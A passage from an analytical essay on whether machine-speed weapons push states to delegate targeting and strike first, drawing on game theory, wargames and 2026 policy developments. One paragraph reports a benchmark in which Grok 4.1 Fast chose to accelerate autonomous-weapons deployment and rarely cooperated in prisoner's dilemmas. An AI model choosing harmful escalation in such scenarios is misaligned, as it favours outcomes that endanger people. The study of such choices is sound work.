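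Suppose the signals are scores, and a score of zero or less means a prisoner's dilemma. The two states' scores differ by at most one point, with every difference in that range equally likely. States with scores below −1 are certain they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so they delegate. A state with a score just under −0.3 sees a 15 per cent chance that its rival's score is below −1, which is enough for it to delegate too. By the same reasoning, states with scores up to 0.4 delegate, then those with scores up to 1.1, then 1.8, and so on without end.

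The argument reaches a state with a score of 5 at the ninth step. This state is certain that both sides prefer mutual restraint, and certain that its rival is certain of this too. It is unsure about what the rival thinks the state believes about the rival, and so on up the chain of beliefs. Better intelligence only makes the steps smaller, so if the scores differed by at most a hundredth of a point, the argument would reach the same state after about 700 steps.

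No cabinet reasons through 700 steps, and probably none reasons through even nine. Acharya and Ramsay treat the chain of reasoning as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions about how their rivals see them. They think the metaphor fits the period before the First World War, when governments misjudged the military technology, but not the period before the Second, when Germany wanted to overturn the existing order.

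With a one-year lag, *g* is 5.2 and *h* is 2.9. A state should now delegate only if it thinks its rival is more than about 65 per cent likely to do so. An even chance that the rival has a worse signal is below that threshold, so the belief condition fails and the result does not apply. Either mutual restraint or mutual delegation can then last.

The type of error also matters. In a third example, the signals come in whole steps, and each is either exactly right or one step too high. If signals are right 95 per cent of the time, a state sees only a 9 per cent chance that its rival's signal is lower than its own. That is below 15 per cent, so restraint could survive even with the two-year payoffs. Very good intelligence can help restraint survive in some versions of the model, but not in the continuous ones.

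The model is too pessimistic about delegation because its payoffs change only once, at the border between the two games, and stay the same however good the signal becomes. A response lag changes the payoffs gradually, and shorter lags make restraint more attractive. If governments are slightly unsure of the lag, the unravelling starts with estimates above 2.2 years and spreads down to about 1.3 years. At that point delegation is no longer risk-dominant, and an even chance that the rival holds back is enough to justify restraint.

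Uncertainty thus removes the range between 1.3 and 2.2 years, in which two well-informed governments could have maintained restraint. In the example, dispersing aircraft and hardening command posts raised the lower figure to 1.8 years, which would restore about half of that range.

People in laboratories don't always behave this way. Szkup and Trevino, in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, found that when signals became very precise, players came close to the outcome that was best for everyone, not the risk-dominant one. In similar experiments, players settled on the risk-dominant choice with practice. The unravelling is better read as a warning that very little doubt can cause it than as a forecast that it will happen.

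### Can talking restore restraint?

Governments cannot reliably reassure each other just by saying that they intend to keep humans in targeting decisions. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, because sending them has no direct consequences and binds nobody. A state that plans to delegate these decisions to machines would rather be the only one to do so, so it has a reason to send the same message as a state that means it.

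Acharya and Ramsay find that talk often fails for this reason. In their two continuous examples, messages from one side never help, however many messages that side can choose from. This result covers the two-year payoffs. When both sides can send one of two messages, such as "we will hold back" and "we will not", Acharya and Ramsay prove that talk fails if *g* is less than a seventh of *h*. The two-year payoffs narrowly miss this condition, because *g* is 0.9 and a seventh of *h*, which is 5.4, is about 0.8. They would meet it if the lag were two weeks longer.

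The paper does not settle whether talk would work when the condition isn't met, or whether some richer kind of conversation could succeed. *Communication In Global Games* (Avoyan, 2018) reaches a more hopeful result for a related family of games with noisy signals. In theory, all four ways of communicating that Avoyan studied should leave players better off than silence.

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) reaches an even more hopeful conclusion from an equally bleak starting point. In its model, governments understand the technology, but each knows only its own financial, political or moral reluctance to build a new weapon, not its rival's. A few would build it whatever the rival did.

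Suppose falling behind costs 10 points, getting ahead is worth 0.08 points, and the cost of building is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8 points. Only 1 per cent of governments would build whatever their rivals did. But a 1 per cent risk of falling behind is enough to make 2.2 per cent build, a 2.2 per cent risk makes 3.8 per cent build, and after 14 such rounds every government builds.

Talk can stop this spiral if aggressive governments are rare enough. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, the toughest governments and the ordinary ones both send a friendly message, and only the fairly tough ones send a hostile one. If both messages are friendly, ordinary governments hold back. If both are hostile, both governments hold back, because the messages reveal that neither is among the toughest. If one is friendly and the other hostile, both governments build.

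The fairly tough governments accept the greater risk of an arms race because they care most about knowing what the other side will do. Once these governments have identified themselves, an ordinary government that hears a friendly message is very probably dealing with another ordinary government, and the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

Ordinary governments that trust the friendly message still risk being deceived by an occasional liar. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, but Hitler did not intend to keep the agreement.

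Governments deciding whether to delegate targeting to machines don't know how much of an advantage speed gives, which is the problem in Acharya and Ramsay's model. They also don't know how much their rivals mind accidents or a loss of control, which is closer to the problem in Baliga and Sjöström's. Talking is more likely to help with the second problem. But Baliga and Sjöström warn that it stops being useful when the gain from moving first is large, because more governments will then move first regardless of what their rivals say.

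With a two-year response lag, a government would delegate against a restrained rival if it thought mutual delegation was only 12 per cent less harmful than the example assumes. With a one-year lag, the threshold is almost 60 per cent. Aggressive governments are therefore unlikely to be rare when the lag is near two years, which is also when restraint most needs support.

### Signals that cost something

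The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that actions can succeed where words fail. In his theory, two states meet twice, and the stakes can be lower the first time. A friendly state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its rival, while a hostile state prefers exploitation.

Cooperating in the first meeting proves friendliness only if the stakes are in a middle range, because a hostile state also cooperates when they are too low and waits for the bigger prize, while a friendly state won't take the risk when they are too high. Kydd showed that a suitable range always exists, however little the two states trust each other at first.

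Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the theory on 321 people, nearly all students. The software set the payments to make each player friendly or hostile and showed both players the odds that the other was friendly. When those odds are one in three, Kydd's theory requires first-round stakes between two thirds of the second-round stakes and twice as much.

Costly signals did carry information. Friendly players sent less than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals when the first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85 per cent when they were highest. Pairs of friendly players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate, as the theory predicts.

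The players cooperated much less than the theory predicts. When a player had a one-in-three chance of being friendly, friendly pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the stakes were moderate. Initial distrust did lasting damage, though in theory the players could have overcome it.

Yoder and Haynes point out that Acharya and Ramsay's pessimistic result covers only cheap talk, so it does not refute Kydd. Acharya and Ramsay suspect that costly signals would often work.

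A state that keeps humans in targeting decisions may struggle to find a signal of this that a rival can see, because removing them may change only the software. The state could buy only drones that cannot fire without a live link to an operator, and accept that jamming will make them useless. That would be a real sacrifice, but a rival would have to be sure that no software update could let the drones fire without the link.

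*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. That advantage is much larger than faster targeting, but the paper's analysis of which costly signals are convincing is useful here. In that setting, money already spent is a poor signal, because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm and so will pay at least as much to look harmless. Similarly, a government that planned to delegate targeting decisions to machines in secret might be willing to train thousands of extra drone operators if that kept its rival from preparing.

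Penalties that depend on later behaviour are more promising. A state could make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or put assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word. The penalty has to exceed what the state would gain by breaking its promise. In the payoff model, a state with a five-year lead gains 9.7 points by being the only one to delegate, so a penalty of 5 points would not stop it. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change when a new government takes over or when the state gains the advantage, so a sincere promise may not reassure anyone for long.

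They also argue that uncertainty makes reassurance easier, which seems to contradict Acharya and Ramsay. A rival deciding whether to start a preventive war may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. If the rival gives each a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, it puts the danger at 12.5 per cent, which may well be too low to justify a war.

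Going to war over a doubtful threat is reckless, but a rival deciding whether to delegate can see delegation as the cautious response. With a two-year lag, even modest doubts about the other side's restraint favour delegation.

### Overrating and underrating speed

These models assume that governments' estimates are right on average. But the hype and later "trust gap" that Horowitz describes could make whole militaries err in the same direction at the same time. In his account, the errors end with calibration, when experience brings expectations into line with a technology's performance.

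Misjudging the advantage of speed could have large effects on delegation. With a one-year lag, a government needs a 35 per cent chance that its rival will hold back before it will do the same. It will need a chance of more than 82 per cent if it thinks speed is worth twice as much, both to itself and to a rival that gets ahead, but only 12 per cent if it thinks speed is worth half as much.

Overconfidence can also make delegation look safer than it is. Horowitz cites experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and followed its advice when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. A government that overlooks such errors will underestimate the harm of mutual delegation, so delegating alone will become attractive to it at a smaller lag.

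His example of a trust gap comes from the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles already worked well when the war began, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew, which probably hurt the army's performance. In a more recent survey, soldiers preferred air support from crewed aircraft to support from drones with identical capabilities.

A trust gap in both countries might preserve restraint for years. But that restraint would depend on a mistake, and if the true game were a prisoner's dilemma, restraint could end as soon as experience corrected the mistake. If only one country has a trust gap, the other may delegate targeting decisions to machines while its rival still doubts that they work.

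Horowitz calls his three stages a simplified model. Some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a period of hype, and accidents can make an enthusiastic military distrustful again. The model does not indicate which stage autonomous weapons have reached. Training can shorten the bad stages. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew only a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much.

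An exaggerated claim about speed can even sway a government that doesn't believe it, if that government suspects that its rival does.

### Claims about which game it is

An analyst can also assume how large the advantage is. *GT-HarmBench* does this in its scenario about autonomous weapons, which states that deploying them against a restrained rival brings a "decisive edge in the air" and is the minister's "best outcome". This assumption makes the game a prisoner's dilemma instead of an assurance game.

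The sentence is there because the researchers built the collection by having a language model match each risk to every game that might plausibly fit it, then write a story for each match with the payoffs in the required order. Risks that involved several actors matched three games on average. The scenario illustrates what a prisoner's dilemma over these weapons would look like, but it is not evidence that states are in one.

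The answers that AI models gave do not show what a defence ministry would do either, only how much the models differ from one another. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate deployment and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit it. Across all the prisoner's dilemmas in the collection, Grok took the cooperative option 2 per cent of the time and Claude 98 per cent.

Some people gain from making the advantage of speed look large. They include companies that sell autonomous weapons, and Amir Husain was running an AI company when he helped to popularise the idea of hyperwar. An air force that wants money for drones can point to a rival's faster machines, and the rival may encourage that fear to deter an attack. Others have reasons to play speed down, including officers whose jobs depend on human control and any state that has a lead and wants its rival to stay calm. These motives do not prove that any particular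 claim is false.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how rivals' interests in exaggerating an advantage can reinforce each other. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and American politicians and air force officers warned that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States, but the warnings had already helped to justify a large American build-up. A boast about machine-speed targeting would be harder to disprove because satellites cannot photograph targeting software.

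## Does machine speed reward shooting first in a crisis?

In a crisis, a government may have to decide whether to fire or wait without knowing how fast its rival's machines are or whether people still control them. Machine speed may increase the first-strike advantage, the gain from shooting before the other side does, and may make waiting more dangerous.

### The householder and the burglar

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the American economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling (1958) imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other may have the same fear. Schelling asked whether such fears could reinforce each other until two people who both preferred peace started shooting.

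In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a game in which each side gets 1 point if nobody attacks. A successful surprise attack earns the attacker 0.5 points, so even a successful attack is worse than peace. The victim loses 0.5 points, and both sides get 0 if they attack at the same time. Each side also thinks there is some chance that the other will attack without a good reason.

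If a side puts that chance at 20 per cent, waiting is worth 0.7 points on average and attacking 0.4, so it waits. At 60 per cent, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2, so it attacks. The two choices are equally good at 50 per cent.

Schelling found that fear does not build up between two calculating players who both know these chances. If both chances are below 50 per cent, neither player has to worry about the other's worries. If one is above 50 per cent, both players attack, because the player with less to fear knows the other is about to strike. Acharya and Ramsay's states lacked this shared knowledge, so a small doubt could spread between them.

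Fear can build up when people act out of nervousness or rely on an imperfect warning system, which may mistake a seagull for a bomber or the reverse. A state that becomes more afraid of attack will demand less evidence before it responds, so it will respond to more false alarms. Its rival is then in more danger and has a reason to demand less evidence too.

Suppose each state starts with a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, and adds half a percentage point for every percentage point of risk it sees that the other will attack. Both chances settle at 4 per cent. If each state adds 0.9 points instead, they settle at 20 per cent. If each adds a full point, they keep rising until one of them attacks.

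### Less time to check and more to gain

False alarms during the Cold War did not start a war, partly because people had time to check them. Ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and bombers took hours. Altmann and Sauer recall that both superpowers received false signs of nuclear attack, with causes including sunlight reflected off clouds and training tapes accidentally fed into a warning system. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, but the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right, and Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system.

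A short human check can greatly reduce the risk of starting a war by mistake. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day of a crisis is 1 in 1,000, and a warning system detects every attack but also gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. About half of its alarms would be false, and software that fired back at every alarm would start a war by mistake in those cases. If an officer has a few minutes to check and can recognise nine out of ten false alarms, only about one in 11 of the remaining alarms is false.

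Machine speed can also increase the reward for firing first, because a faster attacker may hit more targets before the other side responds. Under Lanchester's square law, two equal forces of 100 drones would wipe each other out. If one force destroys 20 of the other's drones before the fight begins, it wins with 60 left.

In Schelling's example, both kinds of change make a side readier to fire. If a successful surprise attack is worth *w* and being surprised costs *s*, waiting is the better choice as long as the chance of being attacked is below:

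(1 − w)/(1 − w + s)

This is the same rule as g/(g + h) in Acharya and Ramsay's model. The table applies it to some invented payoffs.

| Situation | Worth of a surprise attack (w) | Cost of being surprised (s) | A side fires if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schelling's example | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Larger reward for the first salvo | 0.8 | 0.5 | 29% |
| Larger loss from being surprised | 0.5 | 2 | 20% |
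| Both | 0.8 | 2 | 9% |
| Most forces survive a first blow | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |

If a successful surprise attack is worth more than peace, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma over whether to shoot first.

A state that fears surprise also has a reason to hand over decisions before a crisis starts. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a nuclear-armed state that feared losing its weapons before it could respond might automate more of the launch process, keep its forces on higher alert, give field commanders advance authority to launch, or plan to strike first. A navy might similarly switch its ships to automatic fire when a crisis begins. Any of these steps makes the state harder to catch off guard but gives its rival more reason to expect an attack.

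### Swarms at close range

Altmann and Sauer describe how machine speed could turn a crisis into a war. They imagine two rivals that have placed swarms of armed drones near each other when both think war could break out. The software would have a split second to react to a sign of attack, by evading or perhaps by firing back. A swarm that waited might not survive, so each side would be under pressure to use its drones before they were destroyed. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket's flame could start the shooting, and neither side could rehearse the encounter.

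Altmann and Sauer also think swarms would encourage planned surprise attacks. Drones put no pilots at risk, they can be cheap, and a swarm can attack from many directions at once. Small drones would carry a few hundred grams of explosive at most, but that could kill a political leader or wreck an antenna. Altmann and Sauer accept that none of these features would change much by itself, but argue that the combination gives a strong incentive to attack first.

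The pressure to use drones or lose them depends heavily on distance. If two swarms are 500 metres apart, an attack flying at 50 metres a second arrives in ten seconds, too soon for a 15-second human check. At 50 km, it takes nearly 17 minutes, so an officer has time to repeat the check several times.

The low price of drones also weakens the argument, because a state that can replace a swarm within a week loses little by letting its enemy fire first. Altmann and Sauer describe swarms as resilient, and a state with a resilient swarm can wait to fire. The pressure to fire first would be much stronger if the swarm were protecting something irreplaceable, such as an aircraft carrier. Altmann and Sauer also say their escalation scenarios would not apply against an opponent without autonomous weapons.

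### The fear of losing quickly

In *NTI Seminar*, an account of a talk at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Taylor Sullivan writes that Horowitz said machine speed could help a country win a war faster but could also make it lose faster. Horowitz put more weight on the fear of losing quickly, which he thought could lead nuclear-armed states to automate their ability to strike first.

Horowitz and colleagues explain how that could happen. In a faster campaign, the slower side's leaders may see defeat coming or fall so far behind that they can no longer tell whether they are losing. If they believe their government or their control over nuclear weapons is in danger, they may escalate while they still can.

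The payoffs in the table suggest why fear could be the more common motive. When the loss from being surprised rises from 0.5 to 2, the chance of attack that a side will tolerate falls from 50 to 20 per cent, even though victory is still worth less than peace. Few governments would expect a war against an equal to leave them better off than peace, but many could imagine the first day of such a war being disastrous for them.

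To fear an attack, a state still has to believe that its rival might want a quick victory, might be frightened too, or might fire by accident.

### Wargames

RAND, an American research organisation, used a wargame to explore these dangers for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report on non-nuclear crises and wars. The players commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems. They could change how much autonomy the systems had, and did so to show resolve. The speed of the systems also led to escalation that nobody intended.

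Using the settings as a signal is risky because it can frighten the rival as well as deter it. If a navy announces that its ships will now fire automatically, the rival may decide not to test them, or it may conclude that an attack is coming. RAND also warned that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

The game shows that machine speed can cause escalation, but not how often it would. RAND called the study exploratory and recommended more games. In any such game, the designers decide how the machines behave, so the result partly reflects their assumptions. Schelling's model describes a deliberate decision to strike first, which is different from unintended escalation.

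A second RAND study tested the weapons more than the people. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) changed the rules of a commercial tabletop game to add remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles. The battles were between American and Russian companies, units of roughly 100 to 200 soldiers, and began after the decision to fight, so they can't show whether machine speed would tempt a government to start a war.

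### Reasons to wait

Armed forces want weapons they can trust and control. Scharre counts this as a reason not to race, and it is also a reason not to shoot first. Horowitz points out that militaries test their systems strictly, and that leaders dislike limiting their own options when a conflict might escalate. An attacker that relies on a machine-speed first salvo needs it to work on the first day, against an enemy it has never fought in this way. In a 2019 article, which Grauer (2020) summarises in *Article Review 137*, Horowitz argued that speed could encourage first strikes. He added that a state's doubts about its own weapons, and about how the enemy had programmed its machines to respond, could discourage them.

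Distrust of a new weapon is more likely to prevent a planned attack than a panicked one. A commander who doubts the weapon will hesitate to build a surprise attack around it, but may still order its use if the alternative seems to be losing the fleet.

Faster software can also give people more time. Suppose a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive and staff need eight minutes to confirm the launch and brief the president, which leaves 12 minutes for the decision. If software cuts the eight minutes to two, the president has 18. Horowitz argues that the extra time would allow more deliberate thinking. He and his colleagues add that a clearer picture of an enemy's forces could reassure leaders that no surprise attack was under way.

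The belief that AI makes nuclear war less likely is by far the minority view, according to the Texas National Security Review podcast *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026). The benefit is also much smaller at close range, where an attack may arrive within seconds.

Automatic defences can make a surprise attack less likely to succeed, since an attacker gains less if the target's guns respond within a second. Schelling considered this possibility in one variation of his model. If a successful attack is worth 0.8, being surprised costs 0.8, and surprise always works, a side fires when it sees more than a 20 per cent chance of attack. If surprise works only half the time, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. Schelling concluded that a state could benefit from visibly limiting its ability to surprise its rival, or even from paying for the rival's warning system.

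The same defences could start a war if they fired at a false target. A ship's guns that only shoot down incoming missiles are much safer in this respect than a system that also attacks whoever launched them.

A state that disperses or protects its forces so that they survive a first strike removes most of the reward for attacking it. In the last row of the table, a side waits unless it thinks an attack is at least 90 per cent likely. But machine-speed forces may depend on a few communication hubs that are easy to destroy. Grauer reports the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider's argument that crises between heavily networked forces are especially unstable when one or both sides rely on centralised information systems, and more stable when their networks are spread out. A state that links its weapons through one data centre could therefore gain speed but also give its rival a strong reason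 to bomb the data centre first.

History also gives some reason for doubt. Grauer summarises Caitlin Talmadge's finding that new military technologies in the Cold War rarely created a reason to escalate by themselves. More often they accelerated pressures that had political or military causes. Horowitz and colleagues cite Dan Reiter's 1995 argument that pre-emptive wars, which a state starts because it expects to be attacked very soon, almost never happen. None of these cases involved two forces that could both fight at machine speed.

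### Can a faster side defeat a nuclear power?

A nuclear power has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Horowitz argued in 2026 that states are less likely to use AI in ways that could escalate a war at machine speed when they are more confident in their second strike. A state that expects to lose its whole arsenal in an attack may accept an unreliable warning system or an automatic launch, because waiting looks even more dangerous.

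The Soviet Union's Perimeter system shows how that fear can shape a design. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and could not get an answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than the United States. He thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons fits his theory, because Russia sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's. But he acknowledges there is not yet enough evidence to test the theory. He also suggests that dictators may favour automation because they distrust their own soldiers, which could explain North Korea's behaviour just as well.

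Faster engagement decisions would do little to make a second strike less secure. Horowitz and colleagues explain that an attacker trying to sink a submarine that carries nuclear missiles must detect something underwater, identify it as the right kind of submarine, track it, and bring a weapon within range. This can take hours or days, so saving 15 seconds on the approval to fire hardly matters. The attacker would also have to sink all the submarines at nearly the same time, before the others could hide or retaliate.

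If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of sinking each of ten submarines, its chance of sinking them all is only about 35 per cent. In the earlier example of a nuclear standoff, trying for a decisive victory made sense only if the chance of success was above 91 per cent. To reach that, the attacker would need about a 99 per cent chance against each submarine.

This assumes that the ten attempts succeed or fail independently. An attacker that could cut the submarines off from their government might disable them all at once. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) warn that non-nuclear weapons might paralyse or limit a retaliatory strike, which could create incentives for pre-emption. Altmann and Sauer expect the possibility of swarm attacks on nuclear command systems to make rivals more nervous, even if an attacker had little confidence that the attacks would work.

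A faster side might therefore destroy a nuclear power's fleet and still be unable to force that power to surrender. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a decisive conventional advantage could give the losing side more reason to threaten or use nuclear weapons. If the United States or China won at sea within a day, the greatest danger of the war could come soon after that victory.

Horowitz later took a more reassuring view, arguing that even a rapid conventional defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence, because nuclear war plans already allow for losing a conventional war. He made an exception for countries whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because an attack meant to win the conventional battle could look like the start of a nuclear one.

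His theory is about AI in nuclear forces, so it gives less guidance about delegation in conventional ones. A state could keep people in charge of its nuclear missiles and still let its drones choose targets. It might even take more risks with the drones because it feels safe from nuclear attack. Horowitz and colleagues mention this possibility, which strategists call the stability–instability paradox. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described it in 1965.

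### Rivals without nuclear weapons

A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally has more reason to fear losing quickly, because it can't make a nuclear threat after a disastrous first day. In June 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in one morning and won the war in six days. Reiter counted this as one of three pre-emptive wars since 1816.

People chose all the targets in that attack, and machines would have added little because parked aircraft do not move. Israel's advantage came from surprise, good intelligence and the many Egyptian aircraft parked in the open. Machine speed would matter more against mobile launchers or radars that appear for only a few minutes, because an attacker can't list them as targets the night before.

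Speed could also help the country under attack. If Egypt's air defences had fired automatically at the first aircraft to cross the coast, Israel would probably have lost more aircraft and destroyed fewer. But automatic defences might also have shot down an Egyptian airliner during the tense weeks before the war. Egypt chose the slower remedy of building concrete shelters, and Israel could not repeat its success when the two countries fought again in 1973.

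## What are governments doing, and what would weaken the incentive?

A government that worries about machine-speed weapons can make its own forces harder to surprise, or it can seek rules that its rivals will also accept. It can do the first alone, just as Egypt didn't need Israel's consent to build concrete shelters. By December 2026 the major powers had agreed to very little in writing, and their own policies left them plenty of room to delegate targeting decisions to machines.

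### The American directive

American policy on autonomous weapons is based on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that this first version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. It calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify which levels are appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants autonomous weapons banned, found that the revision did not radically change the policy.

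American policy requires a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself to pass a review by senior officials, unless it falls under an exemption. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they fire at objects and not at people. The policy therefore treats speed as a reason to drop human approval, but explicitly only for close defence. Other weapons may also attack without human approval if they pass the review.

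Human Rights Watch objects that high officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". It also quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either nobody had proposed such a weapon, or officials had found an exemption for each one. The waiver also lets the United States respond quickly if China delegates targeting decisions to machines during a war, because Pentagon officials could easily call the need urgent.

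On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. Yearly reviews could tighten or loosen the rules, but a rival has less reason to rely on rules that may change every year.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats military AI as a race won by speed, and says that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfectly aligned systems. By speed it mainly means how quickly the military buys and fields AI, rather than how quickly an engagement unfolds. The Pentagon could follow the strategy fully and still have an officer approve every strike, but it would also be able to drop that approval much sooner.

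In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would be the country's twelfth combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct American forces in operations. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, the command could matter more than any single weapon. Officers often slow the adoption of a new way of fighting that would make their jobs less important, but a separate command would have officers whose careers depend on autonomous weapons.

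### Britain and China

Britain's 2025 defence review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, a network that links sensors to weapons so that forces can find and hit targets faster. Britain's stated policy since 2022 is that weapons which select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". That can mean supervising the weapon in real time or only setting the limits within which it operates. The second option doesn't require anyone to approve each attack, so the policy permits delegating that decision to the weapon. Britain is building the network for speed, and the policy doesn't specify whether speed could also be a reason to drop human approval.

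*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties under the British plans. It also criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm.

China's proposed ban covers only weapons that have all five of its listed traits, none of which concerns speed. A swarm that picks its own targets in half a second would fall outside the ban if its owner could recall it and human involvement was "appropriate". American, British and Chinese policies all depend on the word "appropriate", and none of the three governments has defined it in a way that another could check.

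### What Trump and Xi agreed

The American and Chinese presidents have discussed human control at least twice. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, which Horowitz takes as a sign that both countries want to avoid an accidental war. The agreement did not cover conventional weapons.

Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the interview, in which he also put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

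The first version could cover every engagement decision, depending on what "involved" means. The second would let a president order an attack and leave all the targeting to machines, because a human would have launched the operation. This narrower version addresses the danger that a machine might start a war, but not delegation once the war has begun.

China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it mentions no agreement about military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work, and Voice of America reported that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI,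 according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

A state that planned to delegate in secret would lose nothing by making the same promise. But a vague promise may have some value when the response lag is short. With a lag of one year, restraint is worthwhile if a government sees at least a 35 per cent chance that its rival will also hold back, so a promise that raised its estimate from 30 to 40 per cent would be enough. With a lag of two years, the promise would have to raise the estimate above 85 per cent, which a remark in a television interview will not do.

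### The UN talks in Geneva

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In November 2026 the members met for five days to decide what to do next. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

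*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal's wording weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still spoke of negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and they were gone by 3:30. The final text commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but doesn't settle its content or whether it will be binding.

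Løvold favours a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States. He says they chipped away at the text together, as they had at an expert group's report in September. Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" is the better-documented part of his case. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) also attributes the outcome to Russia, and reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

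Much of the argument at the conference was about whether to have new law at all, so it made no progress on the question of speed. A state that delegates targeting decisions to machines before 2028 will not break any new rule.

### Four measures in the payoff model

In the payoff model's example, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma once the response lag reaches 2.2 years. A measure can weaken the incentive to go first by raising that threshold or shortening the lag. In the table, *a* is the yearly gain from delegating alone, *b* is the rival's loss, and *c* is the harm to each side once both delegate. The sizes of the changes in the table are invented.

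| Measure | Assumed change | Prisoner's dilemma above |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.2 years |
| Both sides harden their forces and prepare countermeasures | *a* and *b* fall from 4 to 2 | 4.1 years |
| Both sides keep a tested automatic mode in reserve | The lag falls from three years to six months | 2.2 years |
| Both sides may automate missile defence | *a* and *b* for all other delegation fall to 1.5 | 5.1 years |
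| Incident agreements and pauses | *c* falls from 1 to 0.5 | 1.2 years |

The last measure moves the threshold the wrong way, although diplomats would probably find it the easiest to agree on.

### Countermeasures and hardening

Governments are already investing in countermeasures for their own reasons. In November, Hegseth reissued guidance meant to shorten the Pentagon's approval process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). If the guidance works, it should also shorten the American response lag, because paperwork accounts for part of any lag.

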